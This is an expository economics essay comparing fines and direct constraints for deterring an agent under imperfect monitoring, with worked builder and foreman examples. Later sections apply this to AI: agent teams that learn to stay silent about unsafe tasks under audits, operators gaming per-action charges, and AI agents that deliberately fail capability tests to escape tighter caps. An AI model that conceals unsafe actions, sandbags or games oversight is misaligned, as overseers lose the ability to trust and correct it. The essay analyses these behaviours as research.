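# Fines versus direct constraints for deterring an agent under imperfect monitoring

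## What the principal can see and what it can do

In economics and game theory, a principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, relies on the conduct of another, the agent, whose interests differ from its own and whom it cannot fully observe. The principal sets the rule, and the agent acts and may gain by breaking it. Examples include employers and workers, insurers and policyholders, and regulators and factories. In the classic definition that the economist Ross gave in 1973, the agent acts for the principal or represents it. Later usage is looser. Rasmusen (2005), in *Moral Hazard*, counts society and the criminal as a principal and an agent, although the criminal does not act for society, and identifies the principal as the player with the coarser information.

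A deviation is an act that breaks the rule, and g is the agent's gain from it. The principal has two broad instruments against deviations. It can charge a fine, F, after a sign of deviation, which leaves the agent able to commit the act, or it can impose a direct constraint, which removes the act from the agent's options beforehand. For example, a speed camera deters speeding through fines, while a governor that caps a car at the legal speed is a direct constraint. Choosing between them is hard because the camera misses some speeding drivers and flags some innocent ones, while the governor also prevents speeding by a driver who is rushing someone to hospital.

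### Becker's question and Weitzman's

The modern economics of punishment starts with Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968). Becker asked how many offences a society should permit and how many offenders it should let go unpunished. Offenders in his model make choices like anyone else, and commit an offence if it promises more than other uses of the same time and resources. Society chooses the probability of conviction and the severity and form of punishment to minimise the sum of the net damage from offences, the cost of catching and convicting people, and the cost of punishing them. By this accounting, eliminating all offences is usually not worth it. The model does not include the option of blocking the act beforehand.

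Six years later, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, Weitzman compared two ways for a central authority to control an activity. The authority can order a quantity, or it can set a price and let producers decide how much to supply. If it knows all costs and benefits, the two are interchangeable, because for any quantity it might order there is (under the usual technical conditions) a price at which a profit-seeking producer would choose that quantity. Any advantage of one over the other must therefore come from what the authority does not know. Weitzman thought economists' habitual preference for prices had little justification. He gave the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to supply planes would be wasteful because their costs differ, but it would be better than setting a price without knowing how many planes they would supply.

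Weitzman derived his formula for comparing the two instruments by assuming that the authority mainly lacks knowledge of costs. He more or less took for granted that it could check what the producer did, but he allowed in a footnote that monitoring alone might decide which instrument to use. In his example, it is hard to record how much pollutant seeps into the ground from an open-pit mine, but fairly easy to enforce the use of a particular anti-pollution technology. The problem of fines and constraints under imperfect monitoring combines Weitzman's choice of instrument with Becker's offender, whom the authority catches only some of the time.

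### Hidden action and hidden knowledge

Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, trace incentive problems to parties wanting different things when one has information the other lacks. Without this private information, their different goals would do no harm, because the principal could write a contract that controls the agent perfectly.

The principal can lack two kinds of information. With hidden action, also called moral hazard, the agent does something the principal does not observe. With hidden knowledge, or adverse selection, the agent knows something about its own costs or circumstances that the principal does not. Usage varies slightly. Rasmusen, who credits the division into action and knowledge to Kenneth Arrow, uses "adverse selection" only for agents who know the hidden fact before they sign the contract, and puts those who learn it afterwards in a separate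 class.

Fines mainly address hidden action. The principal cannot see the act, so it fines something that tends to accompany it. Hidden knowledge makes constraints burdensome. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, describes a state that cannot tell which of the people carrying guns will threaten somebody with one. The state may do better to punish the threat than to ban carrying, since a ban burdens everyone who carries a gun in order to stop a few. The case for constraints is stronger when the state knows more than the people it regulates. If the state knows that an insecticide causes cancer and the user does not, the threat of a sanction based on that danger will hardly influence the user, and prohibition starts to look attractive, unless the state can simply tell people about the danger.

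### Flags, missed deviations and false alarms

Under imperfect monitoring the principal sees a signal correlated with the agent's act and never the act itself. Harris and Raviv (1979), in *Optimal Incentive Contracts with Imperfect Information*, define a monitor as a random variable whose distribution depends on what the agent did. The simplest monitor has two readings, flag and no flag, and two numbers describe it completely:

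- The detection probability, d, is the chance of a flag when the agent deviates.
- The false-alarm probability, α, is the chance of a flag when the agent complies.

The detection gap, d − α, is how much more likely a flag becomes when the agent deviates. A high d alone is not enough for a charge to deter the agent. A monitor that always flags the agent catches every deviation, but its gap is zero, so a charge that depends on its flags gives the agent no reason to behave.

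The evaluator is the person, test or program that produces the signal. Evaluators can have their own interests, but the basic models leave this out and treat the evaluator as a device with fixed error rates.

Much of the theory of law enforcement also sets α to zero. Shavell (2014), in *A Simple Model of Optimal Deterrence and Incapacitation*, explicitly assumes that nobody who refrains from crime is ever sanctioned by mistake. This simplifies the algebra but ignores the fines that compliant agents pay because of false alarms, even when nobody deviates.

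Harris and Raviv wanted to explain why contracts so often rely on noisy evidence. They found that when the agent dislikes risk and must act before knowing how chance will affect the result, the best monitoring contract is a familiar one. It pays the agent according to an agreed schedule if the evidence suggests acceptable conduct, and otherwise gives it a worse fixed payment, with dismissal as their example. They assumed that both parties hold the same beliefs about chance events, and left aside the case of differing beliefs, which they called interesting but more difficult.

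### What a fine does to the agent

A fine puts a price on the act. Becker mentions a newspaper cartoon of a police car with a sign that lists a charge of five dollars for every mile over the speed limit and tells drivers to pick a speed they can afford. Some people find it immoral to put a price on an offense. Becker replied that any punishment does so in the same sense, and that six months in jail is the price of stealing a car, measured in time.

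Whether the price deters depends on the incentive constraint, the condition that complying pays the agent at least as much as deviating. An agent who complies still expects to lose αF, because the monitor sometimes errs. An agent who deviates gains g and expects to lose dF. So the condition is

−αF ≥ g − dF.

The formula for how large the fine F must be assumes a risk-neutral agent, one that cares only about the average outcome. Becker showed that, starting from the same expected fine, a percentage increase in the severity of punishment deters risk-averse people more than an equal percentage increase in its probability, while the reverse is true for people who like risk.

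A fine's effect on society also depends on where the money goes. An ordinary fine transfers money from the offender to somebody else, so society is no poorer apart from collection costs. Most punishments do make society poorer. Becker multiplied the offender's loss by a coefficient b to get the loss to society as a whole. For fines, b is about zero. For imprisonment, it is above one, because prisoners lose their time and taxpayers fund the guards. For a burned fine, where the money is destroyed, b equals one because the agent loses F and nobody else gains or loses anything. A burned fine can deter exactly as well as a transfer of the same size, because the incentive constraint contains only the agent's loss. But with a burned fine, every flag destroys value, including false alarms.

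A sanction imposed less often must be larger to deter, but it can't take more than the agent has to lose, and limited liability caps that amount. In Shavell's example, an act gives the person who commits it a benefit of 50 and has a one-in-ten chance of causing harm of 1,000. A sanction imposed only when harm occurs deters only people with assets of at least 500, since a tenth of 500 is 50. If the sanction follows the act itself with certainty, it deters anyone who has 50 to lose.

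All of this assumes that the principal does what it announced. Commitment is its ability to bind itself in advance to a policy that it may later want to drop. Textbook models usually get commitment by assuming a court. In Rasmusen's, courts punish any player who provably breaks the contract, and Laffont and Martimort assume a benevolent court. Without a court, the principal is tempted to relent, because burning the agent's money after a deviation gains it nothing, and looking for deviations in the first place may use up resources. With constraints, the principal may relent in a different way, for example by lifting a limit when the agent gives a plausible reason why it should not apply this time.

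### Restricting before the act and restricting after it

A direct constraint works even when the principal can't detect violations. A fence around a reservoir keeps out polluters who would never be caught, as well as those too poor to be deterred by a fine. Shavell recommends prevention when sanctions are weak because offenders are hard to identify or have little to lose. The choice also depends on cost. Fencing a reservoir is cheaper than surrounding it with police, but preventing bad driving would require an officer in every car.

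Restrictions can also serve as punishments, which makes them easy to confuse with direct constraints. Becker's list of penalties includes limits on movement and occupation and the temporary loss of a driver's licence. Refusing a licence to someone who has not passed the test and suspending the licence of someone convicted of dangerous driving both prohibit driving. Only the refusal is a direct constraint, because it applies in advance to everyone untested, whatever any monitor reports. The suspension applies only after someone is flagged, so it misses the offenders the monitor misses and falls on the innocent people the monitor wrongly flags. The threat of suspension affects the driver like a fine equal to the value of being able to drive, and this fine is burned because nobody receives that value.

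*The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (Shavell, 1993) classifies methods of enforcement by this timing, the type of sanction, and who enforces. Punishment and prevention can overlap when acts come in a series. For example, taking a gun from a man because he has been waving it about punishes the waving and prevents the shooting.

Unlike a fine, a restriction imposed as punishment stops the offender from repeating the offence while it lasts, an effect that criminologists and economists call incapacitation. Shavell's 2014 model separates this from deterrence. People live for two periods and may commit one crime in each. A crime gains them 10 and does harm of 100; a period in prison hurts the prisoner by 20 and costs the state 5. If the chance of capture is at least 0.5, the threat of prison deters everybody. Between 0.2 and 0.5 it deters only the young, who face two periods in prison (a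 loss of 40) and would also forgo the 10 from a crime in the second period. Below 0.2 it deters nobody. A burned fine could then do no good, but imprisoning the young people who are caught is still worthwhile, because holding one for two periods causes a total loss of 50 and prevents a second crime whose net harm would have been 90.

### A running example

A case with fixed numbers puts the vocabulary to work. In each period the agent may take a shortcut that the rule forbids; a builder tempted to skip a prescribed drying time would fit. In nine periods of ten the shortcut is harmful. In one of ten it is useful, and only the agent can recognise such a period, much as only the builder on site can feel that the plaster has already dried. Measured against compliance, the shortcut brings the following:

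| Kind of period | How often | To the agent | To the principal | Jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9 in 10 | +10 | −40 | −30 |
| Useful | 1 in 10 | +25 | +5 | +30 |

The monitor flags a shortcut with probability d = 0.6 and compliance with probability α = 0.05, so the detection gap is 0.55. It is equally likely to flag useful and harmful shortcuts. The rule forbids both kinds, so both are deviations, and g is 10 in most periods and 25 in the rest. The example therefore includes both hidden action and hidden knowledge.

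In the example, the principal cannot tie payments to its loss of 40, because the loss surfaces too late, or too mixed up with other losses, for anyone to trace it to a particular period. The principal can therefore act only on the flag. If it could tie payments to the outcome, it might not need a monitor. Harris and Raviv prove that monitoring adds nothing when the agent is risk neutral and the contract can depend on the result. The agent then pays the principal a fixed sum and bears all remaining gains and losses, so it takes the harm into account when it acts.

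Fines in the example are burned by default, meaning that nobody receives the money. Sending it to the principal or someone else is an explicit change to the setting. The simplest direct constraint makes the shortcut impossible in every period, including those when it would be useful, because the principal sees nothing that would let it lift the limit at the right time.

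## How a fine deters when the monitor makes mistakes

Solving the incentive constraint, −αF ≥ g − dF, for F gives the smallest fine that deters a risk-neutral agent:

F = g/(d − α).

In an ordinary period of the running example, the builder gains 10 by skipping the drying time and the detection gap is 0.55, so the fine has to be at least 10/0.55, or 18.18. At that minimum, a builder who takes the shortcut expects to pay 0.6 × 18.18 = 10.91. One who waits for the plaster to dry still expects to pay 0.05 × 18.18 = 0.91 because of the monitor's false alarms, and this money is burned. The difference between the two expected payments is 10, which equals the gain from the shortcut.

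This fine does not stop the builder from taking the shortcut in useful periods, when the shortcut is worth 25 to the builder. Stopping it then would take a fine of 25/0.55, or 45.45. With any fine between 18.18 and 45.45, the builder takes the shortcut only in useful periods. The principal cannot tell useful periods from harmful ones, and a ban would rule out the shortcut in both.

### Misses and false alarms

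The smallest deterrent fine depends on d − α, so an increase in the false-alarm rate α weakens deterrence as much as an equal decrease in the detection rate d. False alarms weaken deterrence because an agent who may be fined even when complying has less to lose by deviating. Suppose the principal can buy equipment that raises d from 0.60 to 0.65, or different equipment that lowers α from 0.05 to zero. Either purchase widens the gap d − α to 0.60 and lowers the smallest deterrent fine to 16.67.

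The economist Ivan Png published this equivalence in 1986. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, write his condition as f/g > 1/(1 − ε₁ − ε₂), where ε₁ is the chance of convicting an innocent person and ε₂ the chance of acquitting a guilty one. In our notation ε₁ is α and ε₂ is 1 − d, so the formula is the same. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2017), in *Carrots vs. Sticks*, show that errors weaken a bonus for compliance by the same factor as a fine for deviation.

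The two purchases still affect compliant people differently. Substituting the smallest fine into αF gives a compliant agent's expected payment as g/(d/α − 1), which depends on the ratio of d to α, not on the gap between them. The compliant builder still pays an expected 0.83 a period with the higher detection rate, but nothing if there are no false alarms. A builder who can walk away would not accept an expected payment of 0.83 for a job worth only 0.50 a period. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Accuracy in the Determination of Liability*, asked why reducing error is valuable and how it changes the best probability and size of sanctions. Rizzolli and Stanca credit them with the point that errors discourage people from taking up useful activities.

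More accuracy is not always worth having. *Accuracy in the Assessment of Damages* (1996) covers errors in measuring how much harm somebody did. Measuring the harm precisely afterwards cannot change the behaviour of people who did not know how large it would be when they chose their precautions.

Png's equivalence also holds only if the agent is risk-neutral. A risk-averse agent values an extra unit of money more when it has less. An agent that has deviated pays the fine out of wealth that includes its gain g, while a wrongly fined agent pays without that gain, so the same fine hurts the innocent agent more. Rizzolli and Stanca show that an extra false alarm then reduces deterrence more than an extra miss does.

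Two studies tested this on students in Milan. Each student decided whether to steal 10 euros from another participant, and the fine was also 10 euros. In the first study, with 48 students, 29.2% stole when the monitor made no errors, 81.3% stole when it missed half of the thieves, and 86.5% stole when it fined half of the honest students. In the second study, 144 new students each made a single choice, and the gap between the two kinds of error was larger, with 75.0% stealing under misses and 91.7% under false alarms.

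The value of money at different levels of wealth explains the difference between the two kinds of error, and resentment of unjust fines does not seem to. The difference disappeared when Rizzolli and Stanca changed how much money the students started with, so that stealing brought the same gain in expected utility under both kinds of error. With a gap of 0.5, however, a theft worth 10 takes a fine of 20 to deter, and the fine stayed at 10, so theft paid on average whenever there were errors. The results show that errors weaken a fixed fine, but Rizzolli and Stanca did not test whether doubling the fine would have restored deterrence.

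Henrik Lando raised a different objection in 2006, which Rizzolli and Stanca report. Many false convictions are mistakes of identity, in which the court convicts the wrong person for a real crime. This can happen to someone whether or not they commit crimes of their own, so offending does little to change the risk. Mistaken identity therefore raises α and d by roughly the same amount and leaves the gap between them nearly unchanged. Png's result holds for the other kind of false alarm, in which the monitor mistakes compliant conduct for a deviation. The false alarms in the running example are of this kind.

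### Rare, large fines

The values of d and α above assume a monitor that looks in every period. If it looks in only half of them, d falls to 0.30, α to 0.025 and the gap between them to 0.275, so the smallest deterrent fine doubles to 36.36. A compliant builder still expects to pay 0.91 a period, because the fine is twice as large but arrives half as often, and the principal saves half the cost of inspection. If the monitor looks in one period out of a hundred, the fine must be 1,818, and inspection costs a hundredth as much as looking in every period.

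*The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) sets out Becker's case for rare, large fines formally. If the chance of punishment is p and the harm is h, a fine of h/p makes offenders bear the full expected harm. But if the state can also choose p, the best fine takes everything the offender has, because the state could raise any smaller fine and save on enforcement without changing behaviour. Becker did not formally consider upper limits on fines. Later writers drew this conclusion from his argument, and many of them thought it unrealistic.

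Polinsky and Shavell argue that the state should also tolerate some harmful offences. If the expected fine equals the harm, the people it only just deters would gain about as much from the act as others would lose. Letting them go ahead therefore causes almost no net loss to society, and cutting enforcement saves money.

In Becker's argument the principal changes how often the monitor checks, whereas in one the economist James Mirrlees published in 1999, the principal changes what counts as a flag. Suppose the monitor produces a score instead of a yes or no. Scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a deviation shifts the curve upwards by 1.9. Flagging every score above 1.64 gives d = 0.6 and α = 0.05, as before. The principal can move that threshold, and the table shows the effects in the ordinary period, where g is 10.

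| False-alarm probability α | Detection probability d | Smallest deterrent fine | Compliant agent's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.171 | 0.829 | 15.2 | 2.61 |
| 0.05 | 0.600 | 18.2 | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | 0.334 | 30.8 | 0.31 |
| 0.001 | 0.117 | 86.5 | 0.09 |
| 0.0001 | 0.034 | 292 | 0.03 |

Further down the table, the monitor misses more deviations and the fine is larger, but a compliant builder pays less on average. This is because very high scores, though rare for all builders, are far rarer for those who comply. By fining only the highest scores and making the fine very large, the principal can get as close as it likes to the ideal outcome, in which the agent complies and pays nothing. This also holds for a risk-averse agent if there is no limit to how badly off a penalty can make the agent.

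It does need scores that can give ever stronger evidence of deviation. A monitor that can only flag or not flag, with d twelve times α, cannot produce such scores, so no fine and inspection rate that deter the shortcut can bring the compliant builder's payment below 0.91.

The threshold in the top row of the table produces the widest possible gap and therefore needs the smallest fine, but it also flags 17% of compliant conduct. A court that wanted to make few mistakes would never choose it if most people obeyed the law. *Deterrence vs Judicial Error* similarly suggests that the common law's standard of proof may give the strongest incentives without minimising error, while civil law's higher standard may reflect a wish to avoid error for its own sake.

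The best threshold thus depends on how large a penalty can be. Xia (2026), in *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems*, finds a similar distinction for bonuses when the agent is risk neutral and payments cannot fall below zero. Xia compares monitors by the sets of incentives they make possible, with and without a ceiling on payments. When there are only two outcomes to tell apart, the comparison depends on the strength of each monitor's most informative readings if payments have no ceiling, and on the whole trade-off between detections and false alarms if they do.

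### What keeps fines from growing

The most obvious obstacle is limited liability. If the builder has only 15 to lose, the largest possible fine adds 0.55 × 15 = 8.25 to the expected cost of a shortcut worth 10, so the builder takes the shortcut. Removing every false alarm would not be enough, because the required fine would still be 16.67. Moving the threshold would not be enough either, because even the top row of the table requires a fine of 15.2. Inspecting less often would raise the required fine further.

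The principal can give the builder more to lose by adding a bonus. If the builder receives 3.18 after every period without a flag and still faces the fine of 15, a flag costs him 18.18. The bonus costs the principal about 3.02 a period, because a compliant builder collects it 95% of the time. The principal can also try to seize the gain from the shortcut. Polinsky and Shavell assume for simplicity that offenders cannot pay fines out of their gains, but concede that this assumption often does not hold. If the principal can seize the builder's gain of 10, a penalty that takes everything costs a deviator 25 and a compliant builder 15. The deviator's expected loss is then 15 and the compliant builder's is 0.75, so the shortcut no longer pays.

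Another possibility is to fine someone richer, such as the offender's employer. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992), in *The Structure of Penalties in Environmental Enforcement*, study firms whose employees manage environmental risks. If the firm can observe how careful an employee is and set wages accordingly, fining the firm can have the same effect as fining the employee. If an individual's assets or a legal maximum make fines too weak, Segerson and Tietenberg regard prison as a possible second-best. Polinsky and Shavell would use prison only after the fine has taken all the offender's wealth, because a prison term costs society more than a transfer of money.

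Risk aversion is a weaker obstacle to large, rare fines than it seems, at least when the fines are burned. Polinsky and Shavell show that such fines can be a bad idea when offenders dislike risk. As the fine rises, the state can cut the probability more than proportionally without losing deterrence, so it collects less in fines on average, and this lost revenue can exceed the savings on enforcement. But for prison, where the state has no revenue to lose, they find that the longest possible sentence is best even if people dislike the risk of a long sentence. A burned fine also raises no revenue, so the principal loses no income by inspecting less often and raising the fine enough to keep a risk-averse agent's expected loss of utility the same.

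Very large fines also remove marginal deterrence, the economists' term for the incentive to choose a lesser offence over a greater one. Suppose that in a useful period the builder will skip some drying time anyway and gain 25. Skipping all of it would bring 27 but ruin the wall. If every flag carries the same fine, the builder may as well skip all of it. If the monitor can tell the two breaches apart, raising the fine for the graver one by 3.33 would be enough to prevent this, since 0.6 × 3.33 = 2, the extra gain. But if the fine for the lesser breach already takes everything the builder has, the principal can't impose a larger one for the graver breach.

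For a given monitor, a larger fine also makes it worth more to avoid detection, and Polinsky and Shavell cite Malik (1990) for the point that high sanctions can lead offenders to put more effort into doing so. Suppose the builder can spend 4 to hide a shortcut, which halves d to 0.3. At a fine of 18.18, hiding reduces the expected fine by 5.45, more than the 4 spent. A hidden shortcut leaves the builder with an expected 10 − 4 − 5.45 = 0.55, which is better than complying and expecting to lose 0.91. The principal has to raise the fine to 24 to deter the hidden shortcut. In useful periods the builder still takes the shortcut and now spends 4 on hiding it, which benefits nobody. A principal that calculates the fine from d as measured among people who were not hiding will set it too low.

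### When the agent does not know where the line is

So far the agent has known exactly what counts as a deviation. But many rules require "reasonable" care, and nobody knows beforehand what an inspector or a court will find reasonable. Craswell and Calfee analysed this problem in 1986. The uncertainty can lead an agent to take too much care, because extra care lowers the chance of punishment even beyond the proper standard. It can also lead to too little, because an agent that takes the proper amount may still pay the fine, which makes the effort less worthwhile.

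Uncertainty about the standard can lead to too much care or none, depending on the size of the fine. In a variant of the building example, the plaster should dry for 10 hours, and each hour of waiting costs the builder 1. If everyone knows the standard, the builder waits 10 hours whether the expected fine for falling short is 11 or 15. Now suppose the inspector may demand anything from 8 to 12 hours, with all values equally likely. If the expected fine is 15, the builder waits 12 hours to be safe, two more than necessary. If it is 11, the builder does not wait at all, because waiting long enough to be safe costs 12.

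### Choosing the event that triggers the fine

A fine can follow either harm or a breach of a standard. Polinsky and Shavell point out that to fine people for harm, the state needs to know only how much harm was done. To fine them only when they are at fault, it must also know what they gained. But people who meet the standard then pay nothing, which is a great advantage when punishment is costly, though false alarms reduce this advantage. In the running example, the harm surfaces too late for either approach, so the fine has to be based on the monitor's flag.

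A fine can fail to deter when the agent can choose an event that carries no charge. If there were no penalty for refusing a breath test, drunk drivers would refuse. Chen (2026), in *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, finds the same weakness in a contract that charges the operator of an AI system for each risky action the system carries out. A badly formed command carries out no action, so it triggers no charge. The operator gains from an unreliable system whenever the average charge exceeds the value of a completed action plus the cost of a failed one. A fee on every failed command, at least as large as the average charge, removes this incentive. In Chen's data, one model, Kimi-K2.5, produced invalid commands about 36% of the time. Such failures are therefore common enough to matter, although this is not evidence that any operator has sought them out.

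Two fines of the same expected size can have opposite effects if different events trigger them. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game*, study teams of AI agents that share a reward for completed tasks. Any agent that witnesses an unsafe task can stop it by reporting it, but the whole team then loses the reward. An auditor fines silence to make reporting worthwhile. The agents learn by changing their behaviour in small steps towards whatever raises the expected reward, rather than by working out the best policy and adopting it.

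In the smallest example there is one unsafe task worth 1 to the team. Two witnesses stay silent with the same probability p, independently of each other, so the task goes ahead with probability p². The authors compare two fines:

- A fine for silence, with a total expected value of 3/2 when both witnesses are silent, gives the team an expected reward of p² − 3p/2.
- A fine of the same expected size that applies only if the task is completed gives p² − 3p²/2, or −p²/2.

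Under both fines, the team's expected reward is −1/2 if the witnesses are always silent and 0 if they always report, so reporting is best. But under the fine for silence, the expected reward rises with p once p is above 3/4, so a team that starts out mostly silent learns to be completely silent. Under the fine for completion, the expected reward always falls as p rises, so the team learns to report from any starting point between always silent and always reporting.

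If one witness reports while the other is still silent, then under the fine for silence the report saves that witness's share of the fine, 0.75, but loses the team the task's value of 1. Under the fine for completion, the report also stops the task, but it saves the entire fine of 1.5. A team that switched to reporting all at once would gain under either fine, but small steps towards reporting help only under the fine for completion. Casheekar and Tangirala limit the claim to this example, with exact learning steps, one task and no other disadvantage to silence. They do not show that fines for completion work in larger games.

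Their experiments with small neural networks show that the size of the expected fine does not by itself predict what a team learns. On 24 networks of agents and tasks, they divided the same audit budget in different ways while keeping the total expected fine for silence constant. Under one distribution, teams that had learned silence completed 99.6% of unsafe tasks. Under another, designed so that some agents had reason to report regardless of what the rest did, the figure was 57.4%. Even with this second distribution, only 22 of the 192 runs stopped nearly all unsafe tasks while letting legitimate ones through.

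### Fines that weaken other motives

The formula treats the fine as the agent's only reason to comply. Suppose instead that the builder has scruples about cheating, worth 12 in an ordinary period. These outweigh the gain of 10, so the builder complies without any fine. Now suppose the principal introduces a fine of 5, and the builder comes to think of it as the price of the shortcut and loses the scruples. Cheating then adds only 2.75 to the expected fine, less than the gain of 10, so introducing the small fine leads the builder to cheat. A fine of 18.18 would deter the builder with or without scruples.

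The best-known evidence for this comes from *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by Gneezy and Rustichini. When day-care centres in Israel introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late, more parents came late. Lateness stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Rizzolli and Stanca summarise a theft experiment by Schildberg-Hörisch and Strassmair with a similar result. Participants stole less when the chance of detection was small than when the expected sanction was higher, and only even harsher sanctions reduced theft again. In Rizzolli and Stanca's own experiment, when there were no errors and the fine equalled the loot, students neither gained nor lost by stealing. About seven in ten still left the money alone, which suggests how strongly other motives can deter theft.

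## How a direct constraint works and what it costs

In the running example, a ban on the shortcut loses 3 a period on average because it also stops the useful shortcuts. The builder bears 2.5 of that loss. The ban is still much better than leaving the builder free to take the shortcut every time, which would lose the two of them 24 a period.

Many constraints are less blunt than this. An employer can let a manager spend up to a limit, and a doctor's licence may cover only some drugs. The agent then uses its knowledge within the limit, and the principal has to decide where to set it.

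### Choosing what the agent may choose from

Economists call this problem delegation. The principal picks a set of permitted actions, the delegation set, and the agent, who knows more about the circumstances but may be biased, picks an action from it. The question of how much discretion to give the agent goes back to work that Bengt Holmström published in 1977 and 1984, and *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (2025) calls it classical. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, study a principal who cannot commit to payments that depend on what the agent does, and who can therefore design only the set.

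In the standard example, a foreman decides how much to spend on a repair. The right amount, θ, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only the foreman sees it. If he spends a, the principal loses (a − θ)², so large errors are much worse than small ones. The foreman likes thorough repairs and wants to spend θ + b, where b is his bias. His own loss is (a − θ − b)².

Suppose b is 0.3. A foreman with full freedom always overspends by 0.3, so the principal's loss is 0.3² = 0.09. If the principal instead ignores the foreman's knowledge and orders him to spend 0.5 every time, the average loss is the variance of θ, which is 1/12, or about 0.083. With this much bias, the fixed order is slightly better for the principal than full freedom.

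A cap does better than either. Under a cap c, the foreman spends θ + b if the cap allows it and c if it does not. For a cap of at least b, the principal's average loss is

L(c) = (c − b)b² + ∫ (c − θ)² dθ, with the integral running from c − b to 1.

The first term covers cheap repairs, on which the foreman gets his way. The integral covers the repairs on which the cap binds. Working it out gives L(c) = cb² + (1 − c)³/3 − (2/3)b³, and the slope of this with respect to c is b² − (1 − c)². The slope is zero at

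c = 1 − b,

and putting that back into L(c) gives a loss of b² − (4/3)b³. For a bias of 0.3 the best cap is therefore 0.7 and the loss is 0.054.

| Bias b | Best cap | Loss with the best cap | Loss with full freedom | Loss with a fixed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.029 | 0.040 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.075 | 0.160 | 0.083 |
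| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

At a bias of 0.5, the foreman always wants to spend at least 0.5, so he always spends exactly the cap and the principal gains nothing from his knowledge.

The cap of 0.7 binds whenever the right amount is above 0.4. Over that range the right amount averages 0.7, so the cap equals the principal's best guess of the right amount for the repairs on which it binds. The cap makes the foreman underspend on the most expensive repairs by up to 0.3, but without it he would overspend on them by 0.3. In this example, the best cap leaves the principal no worse off on any repair than full freedom would.

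The cap raises the foreman's average loss from zero to 0.072, while the principal's falls by only 0.036. If both losses count equally, the best cap is 1, which rules out only amounts that no repair could need. A principal that considers only its own losses will set tighter limits than those that minimize the two parties' combined loss.

### Why a simple cap, and when something else

The principal could also forbid amounts in the middle. If it rules out everything between 0.4 and 0.6, a foreman who wants to spend 0.45 has to spend 0.4, and one who wants to spend 0.55 has to spend 0.6. The gap pushes spending up as often as down, so it doesn't reduce average overspending. It only adds noise, which raises the principal's loss on the affected repairs by 0.0033. This is why the best set of permitted amounts in the standard example has no gaps.

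More generally, Alonso and Matouschek show that an interval of permitted actions is best when the two parties' preferences are sufficiently aligned. An interval may not be best when the bias changes a lot with the state, and Melumad and Shibano found in 1991 that the best set may then contain just two actions. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) studies a principal who may choose the permitted set at random, and shows that one optimal rule includes the same default action in every set. If letting the agent have its way in the lowest states would harm the principal too much, the rule also removes a band of actions just above the default. The band is just wide enough that an agent in the lowest state doesn't prefer a higher permitted action to the default.

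Delegation, like a fine, needs commitment, but here the principal must commit to leaving the foreman's spending alone. When the foreman spends 0.5, the principal can work out that the right amount was 0.2 and would like to cut the spending to that level. If it did so regularly, the foreman would stop revealing what he knows. When the foreman spends 0.7, the most the cap allows, the principal has no reason to change the spending, because it learns only that the right amount was above 0.4, and its best guess is then 0.7.

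The foreman's wishes also have to vary with the facts. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) points out that an interval of permitted actions is useless with an agent whose preferences do not depend on the state, since that agent picks the same action every time. The builder in the running example is close to such an agent. His gain from the shortcut varies, but he always prefers it, so he takes it in every period if it is permitted. Permission alone therefore cannot separate useful shortcuts from harmful ones, and the principal can only ban the shortcut or leave it unrestricted.

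So far the agent has had its information without effort. If it has to work for that information, a constraint can make the work worthwhile. Suppose the right action is 0 or 1 with equal chances, the agent has no bias, and finding out which is right takes effort equivalent to a loss of 0.3. If the agent may choose 0.5, it will do so without finding out, because the resulting loss is only 0.25. If the principal forbids 0.5, a blind guess loses the agent 0.5 on average, so it makes the effort and gets the action right. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) credits this idea to Szalay and to Ball and Gao, but shows that it does not always work. In its own model, the safe action that tempts the agent to learn less is also the one most likely to be right. Forbidding that action would still make the agent learn more, but the agent could not take it when it was right, and leaving the agent's choice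 of actions unrestricted is always among the principal's best options.

### An agent whose bias the principal does not know

The cap 1 − b is useful only to a principal that knows b. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, drop that assumption. Their agent is an AI system whose preferences came from training in a way nobody fully understands, but the mathematics also applies to a new foreman. The agent knows its own bias, which is never negative, while the principal knows only how likely each bias is. The bias has mean b̄ and variance σ².

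The slope of the principal's loss was b² − (1 − c)² for a known bias. With an unknown bias, the principal sets the average of this to zero. The average of b² is b̄² + σ², so the best cap is

c = 1 − √(b̄² + σ²).

With no uncertainty, this is 1 − b again. The formula holds only if no possible bias exceeds the cap it gives. An agent with a larger bias would spend the full cap on every repair, so the expression for the slope would be wrong for that agent.

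Suppose the foreman's bias is 0.1 or 0.5 with equal probability. The average is still 0.3, and the variance is 0.04. The best cap falls from 0.70 to 0.64, which is above 0.5, so the condition holds. The uncertainty raises the principal's loss from 0.09 to 0.13 under full freedom, but only from 0.054 to 0.057 under the best cap.

If the principal knew the foreman's type, it would cap the mildly biased foreman at 0.9 and the strongly biased one at 0.5, and its average loss would be 0.046. Asking the foreman his type would not achieve this, because both types would claim to be mildly biased. Bergemann and colleagues prove that no menu of permitted sets does better than the single cap. They take any menu that gets honest answers and replace each set in it with a cap that the agent likes equally well, which never hurts the principal. For the answers to stay honest, these caps must be at least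 as loose for more biased agents. The principal prefers tighter caps for more biased agents, so it loses nothing by moving everyone to one cap in between.

This can change if the agent's claims can be tested. In another example, agents differ in ability as well as bias, and an agent can fail a test on purpose but cannot pass one that is beyond its ability. If the abler agents are less biased, the principal can give a looser cap to those who pass, so nobody gains by failing, and the principal does as well as if it knew everything. If the abler agents are more biased, the principal would want to give them a tighter cap, so they would fail the test to avoid it. Testing is then worthless, and everyone faces the same cap except those who lack the ability to reach it.

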